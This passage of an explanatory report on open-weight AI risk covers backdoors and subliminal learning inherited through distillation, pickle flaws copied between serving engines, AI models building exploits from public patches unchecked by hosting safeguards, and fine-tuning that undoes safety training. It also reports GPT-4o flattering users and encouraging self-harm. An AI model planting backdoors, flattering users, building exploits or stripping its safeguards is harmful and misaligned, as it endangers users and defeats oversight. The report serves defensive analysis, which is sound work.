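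Cleaning the data is not dependable either. Shuffling the numbers among a teacher's replies nearly removed the effect in one OpenAI model. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came up, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the usual preference, and OLMo students 5 to 36%. Kitkana and Arora tried to block the transfer by keeping the student close to its original behaviour early in training. Their student still recognised 49% of digits, compared with 55% without this constraint.

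Nobody has shown how often subliminal learning affects real products. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof. They note that several of their effects were stronger when they restricted LoRA to one part of the model, which is not standard practice. Commercial training data is also larger and more varied than theirs, and they did not test how that would change the results. Flaws in copied weights are the more ordinary danger, because every derivative starts from those weights and can inherit the flaws without any special training.

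Heavy retraining should weaken both kinds of inheritance, but the content of the training data matters more than the length of the training. Wang and Russakovsky needed only small changes to their data because they knew which bias to counter. A company that starts again from a different base model leaves the old one's flaws behind but takes on any flaws in the new one.

Tests of the base model can't replace tests of the finished derivative. Tang and colleagues built teacher models with about the same preference for bears, but some passed on much less of it than others because the statements about bears came at the start of their training documents instead of the end. Testing the teachers' preferences would not have revealed this difference. Testers also need to try a wide range of inputs and the system prompts that customers will use. Dubiński and colleagues' backdoored student models answered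 in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name, so tests without one would not have detected the backdoor.

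## How do flaws in shared code spread through AI software?

A company that switches to a different base model usually keeps the software that runs its models, and that software has flaws too. Flaws in code spread mainly through reuse. If many programs load the same library, a flaw in it affects all of them, and they all get the repair once they update. If programmers copy the code into their own projects, each copy has to be found and repaired separately.

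### The software around a model

Running a model requires a serving engine, which loads the weights, queues users' requests and spreads the calculation over the available chips. vLLM and SGLang are open-source engines used mostly in data centres, Nvidia makes one called TensorRT-LLM, and Ollama is popular for running models on personal machines. Companies then add agent tools, which let the model search files or operate other programs.

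Model files can be dangerous too. Python is the main language of AI research, and developers long saved model weights with pickle, its built-in way of storing data. A pickle file can contain commands as well as data, so opening one from a stranger is much like running a stranger's program. Newer formats such as GGUF, which Unsloth used for its compressed version of GLM-5.3, don't use pickle.

Open-source licences allow engine developers to copy each other's code, and competition on speed gives them a strong reason to do so. A small speed gain on expensive chips saves a lot of money, and the quickest way to match a rival's gain is to copy the file that produces it. That file may also contain code unrelated to speed that the developers who copy it never examine closely.

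### ShadowMQ

In November 2025 Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, described a flaw it had traced through several major engines. It called the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo first found the flaw in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models.

A large model may occupy several chips or machines, so the parts of the software running it have to exchange messages. Llama Stack used a messaging library called ZeroMQ, which has a function that unpacks each arriving message with pickle. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, explains that a pickle includes instructions for rebuilding the stored data, and that the receiving program carries them out while it unpacks. Llama Stack unpacked messages from the network without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the connection could run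 their own code on the server.

Meta removed the flaw in October 2024 by switching to JSON, a format that contains only data. Oligo then searched other engines and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

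This is good evidence that SGLang and Max Server copied the flawed code, but the origin of the flaw is less clear. Oligo found it first in Llama Stack, but the other projects didn't necessarily get it from Meta. Programmers can make the same mistake independently. According to Oligo, documentation rarely warns about functions like this one, and code-writing tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

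vLLM's own code had the problem in more than one place. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another part of the engine that exchanged pickles over unsecured ZeroMQ connections. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that unsafe unpacking of messages also let outsiders run code through LMCache, a tool that saves parts of a model's calculations for reuse.

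The table shows how each project responded to Oligo's findings.

| Project | First response | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON | Fixed |
| vLLM | May 2025: left the old engine unrepaired and relied on a newer one | Version 0.10.0 listed as patched |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | May 2025: added a check that the sender holds a secret key | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
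| Modular Max Server | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, a data format | Fixed |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Unpatched in November 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Similar flaw unpatched in July 2026, with pickle still the default |

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers had decided not to repair it. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), they decided this because the flaw affected only the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and a repair would have required extensive changes. They told anyone still using that engine to keep it on a secure network. An advisory from vLLM (2025) now lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, so people who run older releases in the affected way are still at risk.

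The danger also varied between projects, even though the flaws shared a name. In vLLM, the flaw mattered only when one model ran across several machines in a particular arrangement, and an attacker generally needed to be inside the local network already. Even ratings of the same flaw could differ widely, and The Hacker News gives two severity scores for the one in Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

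### SGLang after the warning

SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but researchers kept finding similar flaws in the engine. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two more features that used pickle to unpack network messages without checking the sender. Orca Security, another security vendor, reported at the time that the maintainers had not replied and that no patch was available. By early April, version 0.5.10 had fixed both flaws.

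CERT/CC notified SGLang of more flaws on 2 April and published them 46 days later, having again received neither a reply nor a patch. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reports that one was in a feature for generating images and other media, which accepted connections from any network by default once switched on.

Another vulnerability followed in July. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack throughout the engine. But the setting that allowed pickle was still on by default, so operators had to switch it off.

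OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a different kind of critical flaw in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. Version 0.5.10 repaired the March flaws, so people who installed it for safety also installed the new flaw.

Oligo points out that SGLang's own list of adopters includes xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Outsiders can't tell from the list which features these companies use or whether strangers can reach their servers. Still, a flaw in a free engine can affect very large organisations, including ones that sell closed models.

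### What public code made possible

Oligo could trace ShadowMQ because all of this code was public. A small team searched the code of several companies' engines without asking permission, compared the files and warned the maintainers. If one of those companies had copied the same file into a private engine, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the copy.

Public code also made the copying easy, and it lets attackers run the same search. Once Meta published its fix in October 2024, anyone who understood the change could look for the same pattern in other code. Modular's fix came eight months later. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no actual break-ins through ShadowMQ.

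Oligo has a commercial reason to make the danger sound large, and its report ends by explaining how its product would catch such attacks. But any programmer can check its comparison of the code. Its finding that thousands of ZeroMQ connections were open to the internet is harder to interpret. Some clearly belonged to working AI servers, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and an open connection doesn't necessarily lead to a program that unpacks pickles.

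The case is better evidence against untracked copying than against sharing code. If the engines had used a common library for their messages, one fix could have reached all of them with the next update. But a flaw in a common library also exposes every user at once. When code is copied, each project's maintainers have to learn about the flaw separately. Sarathi-Serve's maintainers had still not patched this one 13 months after Meta did.

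### Two waits before a fix protects anyone

Even within one project, there is a delay, called the patch gap, between a fix becoming public and users running it. In an open project, this delay often has two parts. Users first wait for the next release while the fix is already visible in the source code, and then they put off installing that release. Sellers of closed software usually avoid the first part, because outsiders see the fix only when the update ships.

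A software update can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the update and work out what changed, even without the source code. This used to take expertise that few people had. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits, or attacks that use a flaw, from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

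SecurityWeek reports that the model finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours. Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices. Closed source code therefore gave little protection once the update was out, although Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos Preview.

### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI then tested whether a model that anyone can download could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment designed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

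Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it releases the version that contains them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details of the flaw. In each trial, GLM-5.3 received one version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and it worked without further help for up to 48 hours.

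The goal was to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker as soon as the page loads. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

A successful attack cost about $1,000 per version at hosted prices. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. Another attacker would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but could reuse it for every new release.

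None of the hosting companies' safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they write that nothing else would have let a hosting company tell their actions from a real attacker's.

The attack on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes, because Firefox's other protections still kept the model away from the visitor's files. The model found that flaw by itself in every attempt. The experiment therefore measured the model's ability both to read fixes and to find new flaws, and the result might have been weaker if the second flaw had not existed.

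Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They expect attacks on that version to be substantially harder but did not establish whether such attacks would work.

Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Chrome is also built largely from public code, so the public fixes alone did not determine the outcome. The researchers warn that attacks might still succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

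### Publishing a fix without publishing the attack

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public one day after a release and reaches users in the next one, six days later. An attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit has five and a half days to use it, and one who needs 48 hours has four. With daily releases, the faster attacker would have half a day and the slower one would have no time, except against people who put off the update.

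Mozilla had already taken some precautions. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September. The security team also keeps its reports on repaired flaws private until most users have the update. But GLM-5.3 could work from the public code changes, and it still succeeded against the last version before the October repair.

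Ament and colleagues advise projects to keep the fix itself private until it is ready to ship, and to move fixes from test versions to the main release more quickly. They also recommend against patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping a fix private prevents outsiders from reviewing it before release, which is a drawback for an open project. It may also be hard for volunteers who do all their testing in public.

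Browsers are among the easier cases because they update themselves. The Epoch researchers were more worried about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Some people already watch small projects closely. According to KIberblick, a maintainer of OCaml, a programming language, proposed a security fix in August, and somebody scanned it ten minutes later.

AI tools have the same problem. Langflow is an open-source program for assembling agents on screen without writing much code. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, says that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure. For Marimo, another open-source tool, the time was 9 hours and 41 minutes. We can't tell from these times whether the attackers used AI, but an organisation that installs updates once a week has almost no protection against attacks this fast.

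Updating immediately is risky because a new release may itself contain an attack. The LiteLLM version with a password stealer, published in October, was most dangerous to people who installed new releases without checking them. A short delay would protect users from a tampered release but lengthen the patch gap when the release is a genuine fix. Projects can give users less reason to wait by having several people check each release before it ships.

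### Servers that strangers can reach

Attackers can't exploit many of these flaws unless they can connect to the server, so CERT/CC and vLLM's maintainers advise people to keep their engines on secure networks. Many people who run open models don't do this. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet, to scan for publicly reachable Ollama servers over 293 days. They found 175,108 in 130 countries. China had the largest share, a little over 30% (The Hacker News, 2026).

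The total overstates how many servers were reachable on any one day. In the scans, 36% of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for 76% of all sightings. SentinelLABS considers about 5,000 servers the most useful to attackers because they were online 87% of the time on average and had advanced abilities.

Strangers can misuse an open server without exploiting any flaw in the code, for example by having it write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. More than 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call tools, so a stranger's request might do more than produce text. At least 201 used standard instructions meant to remove the model's refusals.

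The scans counted reachable servers but did not establish how many ran vulnerable software or how many people had abused them. SentinelOne and Censys sell security products, so they benefit from attention to the problem. Repair would be difficult in any case because the owners are hard to warn. Many of the servers were on home or small commercial networks, and for 16 to 19% the researchers could not determine the type of network.

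Professional hosting companies can be vulnerable too. In November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder reached other internal systems from there and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also obtained chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older service. On 8 November the intruder could have watched the server process customers' requests, including those in its confidential mode. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

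## Do shared models fail together, and are closed models different?

A flaw can affect thousands of organisations if they all use the same open weights, open code or closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. This creates a risk of correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once, or on the same inputs, because of a shared component or cause. Openness mainly changes who can study a shared model to plan an attack and who can switch it off.

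### The mathematics of failing together

Suppose N organisations each run an AI system that has a probability p of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np, whether the systems are independent or all use one model. Sharing changes how far the number strays from that average. Let r be the average correlation between two systems' failures. At r = 0, one failure says nothing about another, and at r = 1 all the systems fail together or not at all. The variance of the number of failures is

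*Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]*

Each system adds p(1 − p) to the variance in the number of failures, plus r times that amount for each of the other N − 1 systems. If 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is ten a day, whatever the value of r. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3 at r = 0, 32 at r = 0.1 and 99 at r = 1. At r = 1, all 1,000 systems fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

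If every failure did the same amount of harm, the total harm from a given number of failures would be the same whether they happened together or separately. Correlation matters when failures make each other worse. If ten hospitals lose their computer systems at once, they can send patients elsewhere, but a thousand hospitals can't.

Adding more systems helps only up to a point. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split the variance of an average into one part that shrinks as the group grows and another that doesn't. For the share of systems that fail, this gives

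*p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]*

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 3 percentage points, however many systems there are.

### From Windows to hiring software

The best-known early warning about software monoculture concerned a closed product. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) pointed out that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. Spare computers protect against random faults but are little use against an attack that works on every copy. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted people to use several operating systems.

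They argued from principle and examples, but did not measure how much damage more variety would have prevented. Their publisher, a trade association, had also warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case. But Microsoft later accepted part of the idea. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company planned to add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. So a supplier can build some variety into a product that everyone shares.

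*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack or sudden shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

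Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though they would make better hires overall if both used human evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm to hire has to take the next candidate from the same list, which contains the same mistakes. An independent ranking would give it a separate assessment of the candidates. The result proves that this harm is possible, but not that it is common. A nearly perfect algorithm would lead to better hires than human evaluators even if both firms used it.

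Later theory is less alarming. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single system can combine many different algorithms and perform at least as well as they do separately.

Even if firms hire well overall, they may all wrongly reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance. If two firms each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, we would expect 1% to be wrongly rejected by both by chance. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 4.

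They then tested whether shared components raise the ratio. In credit and census data, models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. The two sets of models had almost identical error rates, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the difference.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tasks with photographs of faces, models built on a shared base model failed together less than models trained from scratch, perhaps because the base model's much larger training set kept them from learning the quirks of the small training set used for the task. In language tasks, the effect depended on how people adapted the base model. Freezing it and training only a final layer produced the most similar failures. Another method left 99.92% of the weights unchanged, but the resulting models' failures were about as varied as those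 of fully fine-tuned models. The number of weights two models share is therefore a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models from different developers make the same mistakes, an organisation can't get much protection by switching between them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The last three rows of the table show how much each factor raised that rate.

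| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

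Sharing a developer or architecture made models' errors more similar, but models that shared neither still agreed on wrong answers far more often than random choice would predict. Some agreement above chance is expected, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score résumés for real job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have received none, so using different models helped a great deal.

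Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job. In another simulation, where each firm had one place to fill, people hired through a shared model got jobs they liked better on average, because they had more offers to choose from. But applying elsewhere helps wrongly rejected people less when other systems make the same mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that when a shared mistake comes from the training data, retraining on the same sample does little to fix it, and developers need more data.

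Two models may also fail together because a question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for difficulty and found that much of the correlation on the two leaderboards disappeared, and that some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because of a shared blind spot looks like a hard one. For example, when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only when they added other developers' models.

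The Hugging Face data gave a clearer result. Its models were mostly open-weight, and they still clustered more by developer and model family than by their strengths in particular subjects. This suggests that open models' errors partly follow their ancestry.

Adjusting for difficulty helps explain why models fail together, but it matters less to a company choosing a backup model. One that fails on the same hard questions as the main model is little help, whatever the reason.

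Programming tests show that different AI models' failures overlap, but that variety is still useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 models from several developers. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first check on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A 1986 experiment found the same kind of overlap among human programmers, so the problem predates AI coding agents.

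Even so, having three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a less encouraging study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

Shared failure is harder to judge in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, but its method exaggerates the similarity. Two forecasters who always answered "50%" would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would depend only on what happened.

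*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.68 in whether copies of the same model answer correctly. By the variance formula, ten forecasters with average correlation r are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9r) independent ones, or only about 1.4 for ten copies. A simulated prediction market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%.

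Using different models may also help less as they become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, which is a problem for developers who use one model to check another. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern among seven models in a simulated stock market. Having the same provider made no significant difference, but very few of the 21 pairs of models shared one, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

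Their simulation also shows that models can fail together because they read the same thing. When every trader received the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as when traders bought and sold at random.

Evidence that models write alike is weaker. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of the reported similarity in open-ended writing comes from models answering the same prompt, although some remains after controlling for the prompt.

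These comparisons don't isolate the effect of openness, and open and closed models can share weaknesses through distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of open models shared more weaknesses after fine-tuning on the same teacher's outputs, including when the teacher was a closed model.

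### Open and closed models as shared components

| Shared cause of failure | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the weights | Can affect every customer | Can affect every copy and many derivatives |
| Attack prepared in advance | Attackers must use the service, where the developer may notice them | Attackers can practise privately on an exact copy |
| Outage | Affects everyone who uses that service | Affects the customers of one host |
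| Unannounced change | The developer can change the model for everyone at once | People who run their own copy decide when to change it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can end access | Existing copies keep working |

Openness can make outages less likely to hit many firms at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 firms use a closed model from a single service that is down on 1% of days. On a given day, an average of ten firms are down, with a standard deviation of 99. Now suppose they use an open model through 20 independent hosts, each serving 50 firms and each down on 1% of days. The average is still ten, but the standard deviation falls to 22. A flaw in the model's weights can still affect all 1,000 firms in both cases.

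The benefit shrinks if most firms choose the same host or the hosts all rent computers from the same cloud company. Some closed developers also license their models to several hosts, which gives their customers some of the same protection.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees reliance on a few model and infrastructure providers as a possible risk to the whole financial system. A bank can check its own suppliers, but it can't easily see how many other banks depend on them.

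According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most application developers keep a backup with another provider. This should work well for outages, since different companies' services mostly fail at different times. It works less well for wrong answers, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Closed developers can also cause a shared failure by changing a working system for everyone at once, as xAI did with Grok's system prompt. A firm that runs its own copy of an open model can test a new version before adopting it. But central control also lets a closed developer fix the model for every customer at once, which nobody can do for downloaded copies.

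Openness is most clearly a disadvantage when someone attacks deliberately. In the formula, sharing a model raises r, because an input that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. Publishing the weights can also raise p, because attackers can search for such an input as long as they like without anyone noticing. Defenders can search too, but they have to find the weakness first and then get people to act on it. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, since attacks that researchers developed on open models have worked on closed ones.

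In principle, openness could also lower r, because anyone can adapt an open model in their own way. The evidence is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues found that the method of adaptation matters, and Jo and colleagues found that open models still resemble their relatives. Firms that run the same downloaded weights unchanged add no variety to the model.

Openness therefore reduces dependence on a single provider and increases the danger of a prepared attack, but it does little about mistakes that models share because of their data or the difficulty of the task. A hospital that keeps an open model as a backup for a closed one would be well protected if the closed provider had an outage or withdrew its model. It would be less protected against a wrong diagnosis, because the backup might make the same mistake.

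## Can an open model be made safe before release or repaired after it?

A developer can make an open-weight model less dangerous before release, mainly by limiting what it learns and testing what it could do once outsiders modify it. The developer can publish a corrected version later, but the old one stays in circulation. Most safety work therefore has to happen before release, and the available methods work much better against some dangers than others.

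### Why nobody can recall a release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. In August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have deleted its own copy and asked Hugging Face to do the same. The model would have become harder to find, but every existing copy would have kept working.

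Fixing an open model usually means releasing new weights. The developer can't install them on users' machines the way browser makers install patches, because it doesn't know who has the old ones. A firm that has fine-tuned the old weights would also have to repeat that work on the new ones and test the result, which is a good reason to put off the update. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

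An invented example gives a sense of the difference. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a model with a dangerous flaw. If the model is closed and its provider repairs it for everyone after 5 days, the total exposure is 1,000 × 5, or 5,000 deployment-days. If the model is open, suppose the developer publishes a fix on the very first day, and at the end of each week 10% of the companies that still have the flaw install it. The exposure is then

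*7 × (1,000 + 900 + 810 + …) = 7 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 70,000 deployment-days*

This is 14 times as much, even though the open developer acted faster. After six weeks, more than half of the companies still have the flaw.

The total depends heavily on how quickly companies install the fix. If half of the remaining companies install it each week, exposure falls to 14,000 deployment-days. But 50 companies that never update would add more than 18,000 every year. Hosting companies can reduce exposure a lot because one host can update the model for many customers. If hosts serve 800 of the 1,000 companies and repair the model after 5 days, while the other 200 update at the 10% rate, exposure is 4,000 + 14,000, or 18,000 deployment-days. Real adoption rates are difficult to measure because, as Casper and colleagues explain, researchers struggle to track where open models go and how people use them.

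The example also depends on everyone wanting the fix. Someone who uses a model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help, so a later fix does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Fine-tuning tends to leave a base model's knowledge and flaws in place. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them. Some developers therefore try to prevent the model from learning the answers in the first place.

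O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used a list of keywords to flag every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training data. For the strictest version, they dropped all the flagged documents. For a milder version, they used a small language model to check the documents flagged in the training data for the last phase, and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

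The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, they did no better than chance when the possible answers were not shown side by side. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as models protected only by later safety training.

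These results are limited because the models were small and the questions tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to make a weapon. The original test was also easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

Filtered models could also still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, and they did well on biology questions that came with a summary of the relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper may not gain much from the model. That is less reassuring if the model can search for itself. Experts find technical information online more easily than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject has the same difficulty as a novice.

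Filtering seems less effective against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can catch, while a tendency to be abusive doesn't depend on particular facts. They also tried to teach their models false biology, using papers that Claude had rewritten with errors. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the test scores it was supposed to lower.

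OpenAI tried a milder approach with gpt-oss, with little effect. It filtered the training data for hazardous content and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. This doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* results, because a model can learn a great deal from half of the biology texts, but it suggests that a developer has to filter thoroughly to make much difference.

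Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

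| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the company could filter only the new training and not what K3 had already learned. The new training covered hundreds of kinds of task, including long programming projects, and general programming skill may account for much of the remaining rise.

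Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded on its own test, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. But that comparison only addresses marginal risk. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and the 81% doesn't include any skill outsiders could add through further training.

### Training a model to resist tampering

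Developers can also try to make it hard for outsiders to bring out a finished model's dangerous abilities. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous material and to handle everything else as before. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on some tests, and that it stopped models from using dangerous information that someone supplied. But it quickly wore off during ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, so a company could lose the protection by accident while adapting the model to its own work. Models with both safeguards held up best, though none withstood every attack the team tried.

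According to Casper and colleagues, people who invent such methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers have tested these safeguards, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer usually damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make undoing it burdensome.

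How much that helps depends on whom the safeguard has to stop. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can manage 100 can probably manage thousands. They think that good training material may be the larger obstacle. The biology dataset and related tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material, which would require rarer expertise. That obstacle would hold back an amateur far more than a state. But the amateur may not have to do the work. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can share an unsafe derivative for other people to download.

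### Testing for the worst case

A developer that tests an open model only in the form it plans to release learns little about what a determined attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that tests of an open model should cover the ways malicious people could feasibly modify it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues therefore trained private versions of it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

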